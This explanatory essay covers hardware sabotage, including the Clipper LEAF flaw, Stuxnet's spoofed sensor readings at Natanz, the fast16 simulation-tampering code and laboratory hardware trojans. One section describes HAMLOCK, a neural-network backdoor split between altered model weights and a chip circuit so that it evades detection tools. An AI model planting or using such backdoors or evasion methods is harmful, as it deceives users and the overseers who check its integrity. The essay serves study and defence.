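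The Clipper chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a strong cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Its tamper-resistant package was meant to stop anyone from extracting the cipher or the keys. Each chip had its own unit key, and the government split a copy of that key between two agencies so that neither could use it alone.

For each call, the chips used a fresh 80-bit session key. Before sending encrypted speech, a chip had to send a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The block contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data and used to check that the data are correct. The chip encrypted the whole block with a key that all Clipper chips shared before sending it.

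Police with legal authority for a wiretap would record the call and the LEAF. They could open the LEAF with the shared key, read the serial number and ask the two agencies for their parts of the unit key. With those they could recover the session key and listen to the call. To make sure users sent the LEAF, the receiving chip wouldn't decrypt anything until it received a valid one.

Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T's research laboratory, wanted to know how a chip recognised a valid LEAF. The NSA gave him a prototype of a newer product, the Tessera computer card, whose chip included all of Clipper's functions. The card rejected a LEAF when he changed a single bit of it, and it also rejected a genuine LEAF from an earlier session.

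But the receiving chip didn't have the other chip's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the encrypted session key was real. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random 128-bit block had a one in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing. A user could have a chip test random blocks until it found one that the other side would accept, which would take 65,536 attempts on average. The call would be as secure as any other Clipper call, but the police would recover only nonsense from the LEAF.

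*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes the flaw. Blaze hadn't opened the chip, broken Skipjack or learned any of the secret keys. The rule failed even though the tamper resistance had protected everything it was supposed to protect.

Simmons's treaty sensor also used a 16-bit check. A check that short can be enough if each wrong guess goes to an inspector, who sees that it is false, but not if the cheater can test guesses in private, as Blaze could. In Simmons's example, a treaty host could use the decryption key to do the same. The forged reading would be random, but a real sensor would still need a longer check.

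A 32-bit checksum would have increased the number of guesses to about 4.3 billion, but the three parts of the LEAF already filled all 128 bits. Even with the longer checksum, the receiving chip couldn't have checked whether the encrypted key was genuine.

AT&T objected that its phones, unlike the Tessera card, exchanged the LEAF in real time and gave the user no access to it. These differences did make cheating less convenient, because a user would have had to remove the Clipper chip from the phone and connect it to other equipment. Blaze had considered doing this for his experiments, but used the card because it was much easier.

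The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. In a reply that June, NIST (1994) maintained that the scheme had met its basic design objective, which was to give users very secure communications that the police could still tap with legal authority. It also stressed that private-sector use was voluntary. That was a weakness in a rule meant to reach criminals, who could buy something else.

AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on the scheme. The government's main leverage was its control over encryption exports. Companies couldn't easily sell strong encryption abroad, but the government was willing to let them export products with Clipper. It tried several other versions of the idea in the following years, then gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998.

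Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the scheme's end but that the scheme would have failed even with a sound protocol. It required a special chip at a time when software could encrypt messages for almost nothing, and its database of keys would have been a tempting target for spies. He also notes that police could still use wiretaps. The official report available in 2011 listed 3,194 wiretaps for the previous year. Police encountered encryption in six of them, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence.

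## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, 2006 to 2010

Stuxnet was code, and its makers didn't swap or add any parts in the equipment it attacked. It still belongs with the bugged typewriters because it used trusted industrial hardware to sabotage its owner's centrifuges and falsified what that hardware reported. At Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, an outsider forged readings that the equipment's holder wanted to be accurate, whereas the worry with a treaty sensor is that the holder will forge them.

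Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. Researchers have had copies of the code since 2010, so there is strong evidence of what it was meant to do. In November 2010, Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, described how it fed false readings to a controller. Langner (2011) reports that the security company Symantec then confirmed this. There is much weaker evidence about who carried the code into Natanz and how much damage it did there.

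### A plant that expected breakages

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tall tube called a rotor, fast enough to partly separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Reactors and bombs need the lighter atoms. One centrifuge separates only a little, so plants link them in cascades. At Natanz, each cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10, and enriched gas left at one end and depleted gas at the other.

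Iran's IR-1 centrifuge came from an old European design stolen by A. Q. Khan, who ran a Pakistani nuclear smuggling network. The IR-1 broke often, but *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Iran could make new centrifuges faster than the old ones failed. Iran still had to keep each cascade running while centrifuges failed, so every centrifuge had three fast valves that cut it off from the pipes when it began to vibrate. If several centrifuges in one stage were cut off, the gas pressure in that stage rose, and the IR-1 works only in a near vacuum. Iran therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve, which opened when the pressure got too high.

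Industrial controllers from the German company Siemens ran these systems. A controller is a small computer, usually without a screen or keyboard, that reads sensors and operates valves or motors. Engineers program it from a laptop, and the control room's displays show what it reports. Stuxnet rewrote the controllers' programs and hid the changes from the operators. Symantec's main analysis, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), calls Stuxnet the first rootkit for such controllers. A rootkit is code that conceals its own presence.

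### Reaching a plant with no internet connection

The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so someone had to carry the code in. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the earliest known version, which was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. This version spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software for programming controllers. Opening such a file infected the engineer's laptop, which could then infect the controllers it programmed. Langner thinks the attackers either put the code on an engineer's computer themselves or passed it on with a USB stick.

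A later version, from 2009, could spread without Step 7, through USB sticks and local networks. Langner suspects the attackers had lost their direct access to the right computers. The new version exploited several flaws in Windows that Microsoft didn't yet know about, and it carried stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate driver software. Symantec found that between June 2009 and May 2010 the attackers had targeted organisations with a presence in Iran. Contractors were a good way in, because they routinely connected their computers to the plant's equipment, and those computers were less secure than the plant.

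The contractors had other clients, and they probably carried Stuxnet out of Natanz the same way they had carried it in. According to a popular story, it escaped in 2010 because of a programming error, when an engineer's laptop caught it from a controller. Langner points out that this is impossible, since an infected controller contained only the attack routines and not the part that infects computers. Stuxnet eventually reached about 100,000 computers around the world. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, found it in 2010.

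Soviet operators could switch off the Thing and the typewriter implants when they suspected a search, but Stuxnet's makers had no way to remove their code from an infected controller. They could send updates to infected computers with an internet connection until August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers they used. But the code on the controllers needed no outside signal, because it acted when the plant's own measurements met its conditions.

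### Closing the valves

The first version of Stuxnet attacked the system that protected the cascades from broken centrifuges. It looked for a large Siemens controller, the S7-417, with a matching configuration. At Natanz, one S7-417 managed the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. This agrees with *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), which describes an attack on six of the 18 cascades in a module. The paper is from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank that studies nuclear proliferation.

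After infection, the code placed itself between the controller's normal program and the electrical signals going in and out. At first it only passed the signals along, so the plant ran as usual. It waited for an unusual combination of conditions in the process and then attacked in this order:

1. It recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds and replayed them in a loop. The normal program kept running on these old readings, and so did the displays and alarms in the control room.
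2. It closed the valves on every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages, so that gas could no longer leave the cascade at either end. It also cut off some of the centrifuges in between, but none at the feed stage.
3. It kept the exhaust valves closed while gas continued to flow in, and the pressure rose.

Keeping the exhaust valves closed was difficult because each had its own small pressure controller, which would open it automatically. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of the sensors. A pressure controller uses this calibration to convert an electrical signal into a pressure reading. With false values, the controller would read any signal as normal pressure and never open the valve.

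At room temperature the uranium gas turns solid at about 100 millibars, a tenth of atmospheric pressure. If the attack had continued until the pressure reached that level, it would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. The code monitored the centrifuges and stopped the attack before then. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps weeks after the attack, and the breakages would look like ordinary failures.

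Nobody outside Iran knows whether this version broke anything. It depended on the exact layout of the cascades, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages, which would have made the attack useless.

### Changing the speed

The 2009 version still contained the valve attack but no longer ran it. Instead, it attacked the smaller controllers that set the speed of the rotors through devices called frequency converters. A converter supplies the motor with alternating current, and the frequency of the current determines how fast the rotor turns. At 1,064 Hz, a rotor makes 1,064 turns a second, or nearly 64,000 a minute.

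To recognise its target, the code checked for a particular Siemens processor and communications module, and then for at least 33 frequency converters from two manufacturers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Iran. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, couldn't confirm that Natanz used either make. The IAEA, whose inspectors visited the plant regularly, didn't know either. But the code gave the motor's normal frequency as 1,064 Hz, the same figure a government official had given Albright's institute for the IR-1 centrifuge in mid-2008, long before Stuxnet was publicly known. The code for the valve attack also pointed to Natanz, because it matched the arrangement of the cascades there.

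In its first sequence, the code told the converters to raise the frequency to 1,410 Hz and returned the system to normal after 15 minutes. In a thin spinning tube, the stress that pulls the wall apart is

σ = ρv², with v = πDf

where ρ is the density of the metal, v the speed of the wall, D the tube's diameter and f the number of turns per second. The stress therefore rises with the square of the frequency:

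(1410/1064)² ≈ 1.325² ≈ 1.76

A speed increase of about a third thus raises the stress by about three quarters. Albright and colleagues put the wall speed at 334 metres per second in normal operation and 443 at 1,410 Hz. The tubes were high-strength aluminium with a density of about 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre, so the stress rises from roughly 312 to 550 megapascals, close to the 570 or so at which such an alloy breaks. This is consistent with the institute's estimate that the rotor can withstand no more than 440 to 450 metres per second.

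The rotors may never have reached 1,410 Hz. The code told the Finnish converters to speed up by 0.3525 Hz per second. Going from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz at that rate takes more than 16 minutes, and the attack ended after 15, at about 1,381 Hz. The stress on the rotors would then have been 1.68 times its level at 1,064 Hz, just short of breaking the metal. Officials told the institute that Iran often ran its centrifuges more slowly, at 1,007 Hz, to reduce breakages, and from there they would have reached only 1,324 Hz. Even so, a rotor might have hit a resonant frequency and shaken itself apart.

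About 27 days later, the code ran its second sequence, which commanded the converters to slow to 2 Hz and then return to normal speed. An IR-1 runs above some of its resonant frequencies, so it vibrates each time it passes through one while slowing down or speeding up, and any of these passes can break it. Langner says the centrifuges almost stopped during the 50-minute attack. Albright and colleagues thought the centrifuges might slow so gradually that they lost less than 200 Hz, and so passed through fewer resonant frequencies. The code then waited another 27 days and started over.

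Langner, who discovered that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings, says it did so only during the valve attack, although most accounts say it did so while changing the centrifuges' speeds. During the speed attack, the code suspended the controller's normal program, which normally updated the speed values in the controller's memory. The old values therefore stayed there, and any display that read them would have shown a normal speed. The speed hardly changes in ordinary operation, so a constant figure wouldn't have looked odd.

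Iran's monitoring was weak because the displays depended on the controllers under attack. An instrument independent of those controllers would have shown that something was wrong. Langner notes that staff in the hall could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Engineers could also have found the code by comparing a controller's program with a clean copy, but only from an uninfected computer, because an infected one hid the changes.

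### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate is about 1,000. It comes from Albright and colleagues, who inferred it from the IAEA's quarterly reports. These reports count cascades in use and don't list broken centrifuges. The largest change was in a module called A26, which had 18 cascades:

| Date | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
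| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

By the end of January, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades containing 1,804 centrifuges. Not all of these were necessarily broken, and the institute concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. IAEA camera footage offers some support for this conclusion. Warrick (2011) reports in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* that the cameras had recorded workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment.

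Some breakage was normal. Officials close to the IAEA told the institute that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a year. The plant had 8,692 installed in November 2009, so even if all of them had been running, normal breakage would have been at most about 220 in three months. Something unusual evidently happened in A26 that winter, but that doesn't prove Stuxnet caused it.

Albright and colleagues doubted that a batch of badly made centrifuges had failed together, because A24, the module Iran had built first, ran fairly well, and because bad parts would probably have failed sooner. But they called Stuxnet only "a reasonable explanation". The speed attack didn't stop the plant's safety systems from emptying a cascade of gas, so those systems may have saved some centrifuges. Langner also accepts that the problems could have had another cause, because no outsider knows how many controllers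 were infected.

Iranian officials gave inconsistent accounts. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier but that staff had caught it before it did any harm. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that enemies had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges with "the software they had installed in electronic parts". Ahmadinejad had reason to play down the damage but little reason to invent it, so his admission is fairly good evidence that some centrifuges broke.

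### How long the delay was

Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back two years. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) says several years, without explaining the figure. If either figure means a delay in enrichment, it is hard to reconcile with the production data. Natanz produced enriched uranium significantly faster between November 2009 and February 2010, when the centrifuges in A26 were failing, and kept up the higher rate for months afterwards.

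Production might have grown more without the sabotage. Albright and colleagues noted that it remained far below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve, and that through August 2010 the plant was using more gas for each kilogram it enriched. In a later report, however, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) found that the plant's yield from a given amount of gas had gone up after the attack. In February 2011 the institute called the effect of the attack significant but, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), said the attack hadn't stopped Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium.

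In summer 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve. Langner therefore thinks that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have gained the attackers no more time than the slow approach did. Pakistan still developed nuclear weapons after an earthquake destroyed 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981.

The slow approach also made Iran's engineers doubt their own work, and after 2010 they had reason to suspect sabotage whenever something failed. In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised the possibility that Stuxnet was responsible, and Iran may have been clearing the code out of its systems. Nobody has a good way to measure how much time such suspicion wastes. Iran plausibly lost about 1,000 centrifuges, but the estimate of a two-year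 delay is one expert's judgement.

### Doctored parts

Foreign agencies had sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment before they used code. In January 2010 the *New York Times* reported that a foreign intelligence operation had tampered with power units that Iran bought in Turkey for its centrifuges. Albright and colleagues think these were frequency converters and say Iran used some of them in a smaller pilot plant at Natanz, where the damage was limited. American press reports have also described vacuum pumps that looked sound but had been altered to fail. Nobody has publicly produced any of these parts, so the evidence consists of what officials told journalists.

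The method is plausible, because Iran had the same weakness as the Soviet buyers in the Farewell affair. Siemens stopped selling controllers to Iran after learning that earlier ones had probably gone to the nuclear programme, so Iran relied on smugglers. It couldn't ask the manufacturer to confirm that a part was genuine, and the seller might be a front company working for a foreign service. Iran changed its suppliers of frequency converters several times, which may have given it some accidental protection, since Stuxnet's speed attack worked only on two makes.

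### The Dutch engineer

Journalists have given two accounts of who took the first version into Natanz. In *Revealed*, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the plant by posing as a mechanic for a front company. In January 2024 Modderkolk published a different account in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, naming Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked for a transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife.

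According to *de Volkskrant*, the AIVD recruited van Sabben in 2005 after American and Israeli agencies asked for its help. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* reports that one of the newspaper's sources said van Sabben installed a water pump at Natanz that contained the code. Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". A plain pump contains no computer. An engineer who installs one may bring a laptop or a USB stick to set up its controls, which would fit what the first version needed, but no source has described this happening.

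Van Sabben can't settle the question because he died in a motorcycle accident in the United Arab Emirates. SecurityWeek dates his death to two weeks after the attack, while DutchNews.nl dates it to two years after. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, spoke to the newspaper but wouldn't confirm the account of the pump because the matter was still classified. Hayden had reportedly told one of the newspaper's sources that Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop. Security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted that figure.

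*De Volkskrant*'s claim that the AIVD recruited van Sabben is much better supported than its claim about the pump, because the newspaper spoke to dozens of people, including 19 from the two Dutch intelligence services. It also reported that the Dutch government at the time didn't know a Dutch citizen had carried out the sabotage, and several members of parliament called for an inquiry. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the services are unlikely to have acted on their own.

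### An earlier program called fast16

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described sabotage code from 2005 that nobody had publicly analysed before. The code's name, fast16, had appeared in NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017, and someone uploaded a copy of the code to a public malware-scanning site that October. A SentinelOne researcher, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, found the copy in 2019 but couldn't work out its purpose. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* recounts that he and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk later deciphered it using AI.

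Fast16 falsified the results of engineering software and didn't touch any machinery. It copied itself to other computers on the local network, but no further, and avoided those with any of 18 security products. The two researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2026) say it spread so that a whole facility would get equally wrong answers. An engineer who repeated a calculation on the next computer would have got the same wrong result.

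Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, identified two of the targeted programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The code interfered only when a simulation involved high explosives and a material denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and exceeds 30 only when explosives compress it, as they do in an implosion bomb.

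In one version of the attack, the code began to reduce the calculated pressure at a density of 30, at a rate that would bring it down to 1% of the true value at 60. If the reduction follows a straight line, the fraction that remains at density ρ is

1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30)/30

This gives about 95% at a density of 31.5 and 90% at 33. The error starts small, so an engineer could easily overlook it.

Researchers disagree about what the engineers would have concluded. The physicist David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter Zero Day that the low pressures would have made them think their design was failing, and that they might then have added explosive or changed their calculations to fix a problem that didn't exist. But when Symantec ran a tampered simulation, the uranium became more compressed than it should have, presumably because a material that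 pushes back less is easier to squeeze. That could have made a poor design look good. Symantec leaves the question open and adds that an expert might have noticed the inconsistent results.

The code could recognise up to ten versions of the software, and the attackers seem to have added one of the older versions after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers noticed something wrong and went back to an earlier version, which the attackers then targeted too. If so, the attackers could find out which version the engineers were using.

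Fast16 and Stuxnet were in development at nearly the same time. Fast16's timestamp is 30 August 2005, and by that November Stuxnet's makers were registering the internet addresses they would use to control it. Zetter Zero Day reports that they tested Stuxnet in the United States in early 2006 and that it reached Iran in autumn 2007. News reports in April described fast16 as at least five years older than Stuxnet, which is true only when counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Stuxnet was the first known code to attack industrial machinery, but it was probably not the first code to sabotage a nuclear programme.

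Nobody has identified a victim. Albright is confident that the target was Iran, which used both programs, but can't rule out North Korea or Syria. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date on the code. Albright thinks the work continued on a smaller scale, mostly as computer simulations, which would have made the software an attractive target. Symantec thanks Albright's institute for its help with the analysis, so the two aren't fully independent. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports evidence that the United States may have made the code. The mention of the code in the NSA's tools supports this, but an ally could have made it instead.

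## Hidden circuits inside chips: what laboratories have shown, 2008 to 2026

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has used a trojan built into a chip's own circuitry. Investigators recovered Stuxnet and the Selectric implants from their targets, but the evidence about chip trojans comes from laboratories. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that nobody had found a real one and that all the examples were academic.

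A few cases come close to showing that an intelligence service hid a circuit inside a chip. Gus Weiss wrote that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, but nobody has produced one or said what was wrong with it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on hidden circuits in AI hardware, mentions documented backdoors in military-grade chips. The best-known example is a programmable chip from the American company Actel. Researchers reported an undocumented means of access in it in 2012. The manufacturer called it a factory test feature, and there is no public evidence that an intelligence service put it there. The implant that Bloomberg described on Supermicro's boards would have been a separate part, not a circuit hidden inside an existing chip.

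### Why tests miss a trigger

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which detects a chosen condition, and a payload, which then does the harm, such as leaking a key or shutting the chip down.

Manufacturers test a chip by feeding it inputs and comparing the outputs with those of a simulation. Levine explains that the software generating these inputs can find faults in a chip's intended functions. It has no information about logic that someone has added, so it can't identify the inputs that would activate a trojan.

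That leaves trying inputs at random. Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, and a tester can try a billion values a second. Trying them all takes

2⁶⁴/10⁹ ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

A full day of testing has about a one in 214,000 chance of hitting the right value. A 32-bit trigger would be a poor choice, because the same tester could try every value in 4.3 seconds.

A long trigger needs very little extra circuitry. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on verifiable chips from a cryptocurrency research organisation, estimates that checking for a fixed 64-bit value takes a little over 100 gates, the small circuits that each perform one logical operation. Those gates contain more than 400 transistors in total, and a chip can have billions.

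A trigger can also depend on the data a chip has stored. *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, by King, Tucek and colleagues, gives the example of a processor with 16 registers of 32 bits and two small memories of 16 and 64 kilobytes. These hold 655,872 bits in total, so the processor has at least 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² possible states, and no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

Testers can also measure a chip's power use or timing and compare the results with those from a chip they know is clean. But measurements always differ slightly between clean chips of the same design, and a small trojan can change them by less than that.

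### The malicious processor of 2008

King's group at the University of Illinois wanted to show that a trojan could perform more than one fixed function. They modified the open-source Leon3 processor and ran the altered design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The resulting computer ran ordinary Linux.

An outside attacker began by sending the computer a network packet. The operating system had to read the packet before discarding it, and a particular sequence of bytes in the packet made the processor load the rest as hidden firmware. This firmware then made the login program accept a password the attacker had chosen. The attacker could send different firmware later, so the same circuits could support many attacks.

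The trojan added 1,341 gates to a processor with about 1.79 million, an increase of 0.08%. If the hidden firmware ran continuously, it slowed other programs by 13% on average, because it took up part of the processor's fast memory. Using the trojan briefly to log in and steal a file slowed the computer by only 1.34%, compared with 1.32% when the researchers did the same with the real password.

The attack required access to the design files, where the researchers added 117 lines to about 11,200. An attacker at a foundry usually has only the finished layout, and later researchers studied what such an attacker could do with the layout alone.

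### Changes smaller than a gate

Chipmakers create transistors by doping silicon, which means adding traces of other elements to control how it conducts. Each transistor needs two types of doping in the right places. Becker and colleagues showed that a foundry could switch the type in selected transistors so that a circuit always gave the same output. The change adds no gates or wires, and the metal layers look as they should.

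They applied the idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces its output by encrypting a 128-bit counter with a 128-bit key, both of which are supposed to be random. The trojan fixed the whole key and 96 bits of the counter, leaving only 32 random bits. An attacker who knows the fixed values has only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possibilities to try, which takes 72 minutes at a million per second. As with Crypto AG's rigged machines, the output passed standard statistical tests for randomness.

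The generator also had a built-in self-test, which ran a fixed input through the circuit and compared a checksum of the result with a stored one. An attacker could choose the values the trojan held constant so that the checksum still matched. Becker and colleagues concluded that such self-tests are good at finding defects but not trojans.

In a second design, researchers left the logic unchanged and altered only the power use of two gates. For some inputs, one of these gates used nearly twice as much energy as before, so someone measuring the chip's power use could recover a secret key.

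Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues soon refuted the claim that these changes were almost invisible. In *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* (2014), they made a chip to test it and could tell the two types of doping apart with an electron microscope or an ion beam. Doing that evenly across a whole chip would still be expensive.

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) made the trigger smaller by using an analogue circuit. A digital trigger needs many gates to recognise a long sequence. Theirs used a capacitor that gained a little charge each time a nearby wire switched between 0 and 1, and lost charge in between. When the capacitor was full, the circuit changed the bit that records whether the running program has full control of the processor.

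A simple model shows why ordinary use wouldn't set it off. Suppose each switch of the wire adds a tenth of the charge needed, and 5% of the stored charge leaks away between switches. After n switches the charge, as a share of the amount needed, is

0.1 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05

The stored charge passes the level the trigger needs at the 14th switch. If the wire switches only a tenth as often, about 40% of the charge leaks away between switches, and the charge never rises above a quarter of that level. An attacker can write a program that makes the wire switch rapidly for long enough, but a tester is unlikely to do so by accident.

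The trojan needed as little as one gate and fitted into empty space in a finished chip layout. Yang and colleagues had a processor manufactured with the trojan in it, and the attack worked. This is stronger evidence than the 2008 trojan, which ran on a reconfigurable chip.

### A backdoor split between a model and its chip

AI researchers have long known that someone can plant a backdoor in a neural network that leaves the network working normally until the input contains a particular mark. A backdoored image classifier might label any picture with a small red square in it as a cat. The whole backdoor is in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and security tools can often find it.

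HAMLOCK moves most of the backdoor into the chip. Amgain and colleagues changed the weights of at most three of the network's neurons so that they produced unusually high values when the mark appeared. These values did not affect the rest of the network, which still classified the picture correctly. On the altered chip, one hidden circuit checked for the high values, and a second raised the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others.

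The first circuit could be very small because eight of the 32 bits in such a number, called the exponent, give its approximate size. The circuit only had to compare those eight bits with a threshold. The simplest version needed to read only one bit, which shows whether the number is positive or negative.

In tests on four sets of images, the simplest version of the attack made the model misclassify every marked picture when the altered chip was included. Without the chip, the model gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of them. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 2.6 percentage points. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that two tools for detecting tampered models found nothing, although such tools catch the same mark almost every time when it is planted in the usual way. The tools look for inputs that make the model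 give wrong answers, and the mark rarely does that without the altered chip.

The evidence that the hardware half would escape detection is weaker. The researchers estimated the circuits' size with commercial design software but didn't make a chip. They put the extra area and power at as little as 0.01%, but Help Net Security reports that power use rose by a few per cent in one of the designs. They didn't run logic tests or power measurements, which they argued would be impractical.

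The attack also assumes that a manufacturer can alter both the model and the chip. Amgain and colleagues considered specialised chips for devices such as cars, and excluded the general-purpose processors used in data centres. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expected the trigger to work with language models too, but that research on them was still under way. As defences, he suggested inspecting the finished chip and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

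### Comparing a chip with its layout

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), a German-led group including Puschner and Moos tested the first of these defences on four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller features allow more circuitry in the same area. The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one team altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. A second team then had to find where the files and the chips differed, without knowing what to look for.

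Designers assemble most digital chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. The first team made ten changes per chip. Four made it look as if the factory had added a cell, and the other six as if the factory had swapped one cell for another. The second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the file.

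| Feature size | Cells | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. They also had 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, which is few enough for people to check by eye. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, and the researchers hoped a cleaner room and a better microscope would solve the problem.

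A later analysis of the same images suggests that they would solve only part of it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, looked for cells that do different things but look the same. They compared the positions of the vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and scored each pair of cells by the share of dots that matched, so 12 matches out of 16 gave a score of 0.75.

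Five pairs of cells scored a perfect 1 at 28 nm, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. None did at 65 nm, where the closest pair scored 0.97. The two cells in a matching pair usually give opposite outputs. For example, one might output 1 when its two inputs differ, and the other when they are the same. A better image of the same layer can't distinguish two cells whose dots are in identical places.

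The new method found all 24 swapped cells from the 2023 test, including the three that the first group missed. It also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip, where it misidentified bright specks as vias. But the 2023 team chose its changes at random, and an attacker would choose the cells hardest to tell apart.

Dorschel and colleagues showed that such an attacker could make Ibex, an open-source processor core, treat every program as if it had full privileges by swapping two cells in a 28 nm layout or three in a 65 nm one. They didn't manufacture either version. The trojan had no trigger and was always active, so a program could reveal it by trying to do something forbidden and succeeding.

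As a defence, the researchers redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine types of cell that make up the identical pairs, which increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the design.

Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, though they studied only one 28 nm library. Large chips are also slow to image. Imaging just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours. At that rate, Nvidia's H100, an AI processor that covers 814 square millimetres, would take about three and a half years. Faster microscopes would shorten this, but the H100's smaller features would also need sharper images.

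Since imaging destroys the chip, inspectors can only check a sample. If someone has altered the masks, every chip printed from them has the trojan, and imaging one may be enough to find it. But a foundry could use a second, altered set of masks for only a few orders, and a random sample could then easily miss those chips, as with the treaty sensors. If 1% of the chips are altered, imaging 20 takes a month at 36 hours each and still leaves an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of finding no altered ones.

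All of these detection methods need a trustworthy reference, as the NSA's comparison of typewriters did, so they can't reveal a trojan that a dishonest designer put in the layout itself.

### Infrared inspection and open designs

Silicon lets some infrared light through, while metal blocks it. The hardware designer Bunnie has used this to develop a way to photograph a chip from the back without destroying it. According to Flashbots, the images show which areas have no transistors, but they reveal little about the circuits elsewhere and nothing about the wiring in the upper layers.

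Infrared light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of about a micrometre, and an ordinary lens can't separate details much smaller than half of that. On the 28 nm chip in the Bochum test, the average cell covered about 0.66 square micrometres, equivalent to a square roughly 0.8 micrometres across, so it would appear as little more than a blur. A 64-bit trigger of 100 such cells would cover about 66 square micrometres, which might be enough to notice as a change in density, but a change to doping or a swap between lookalike cells would not show.

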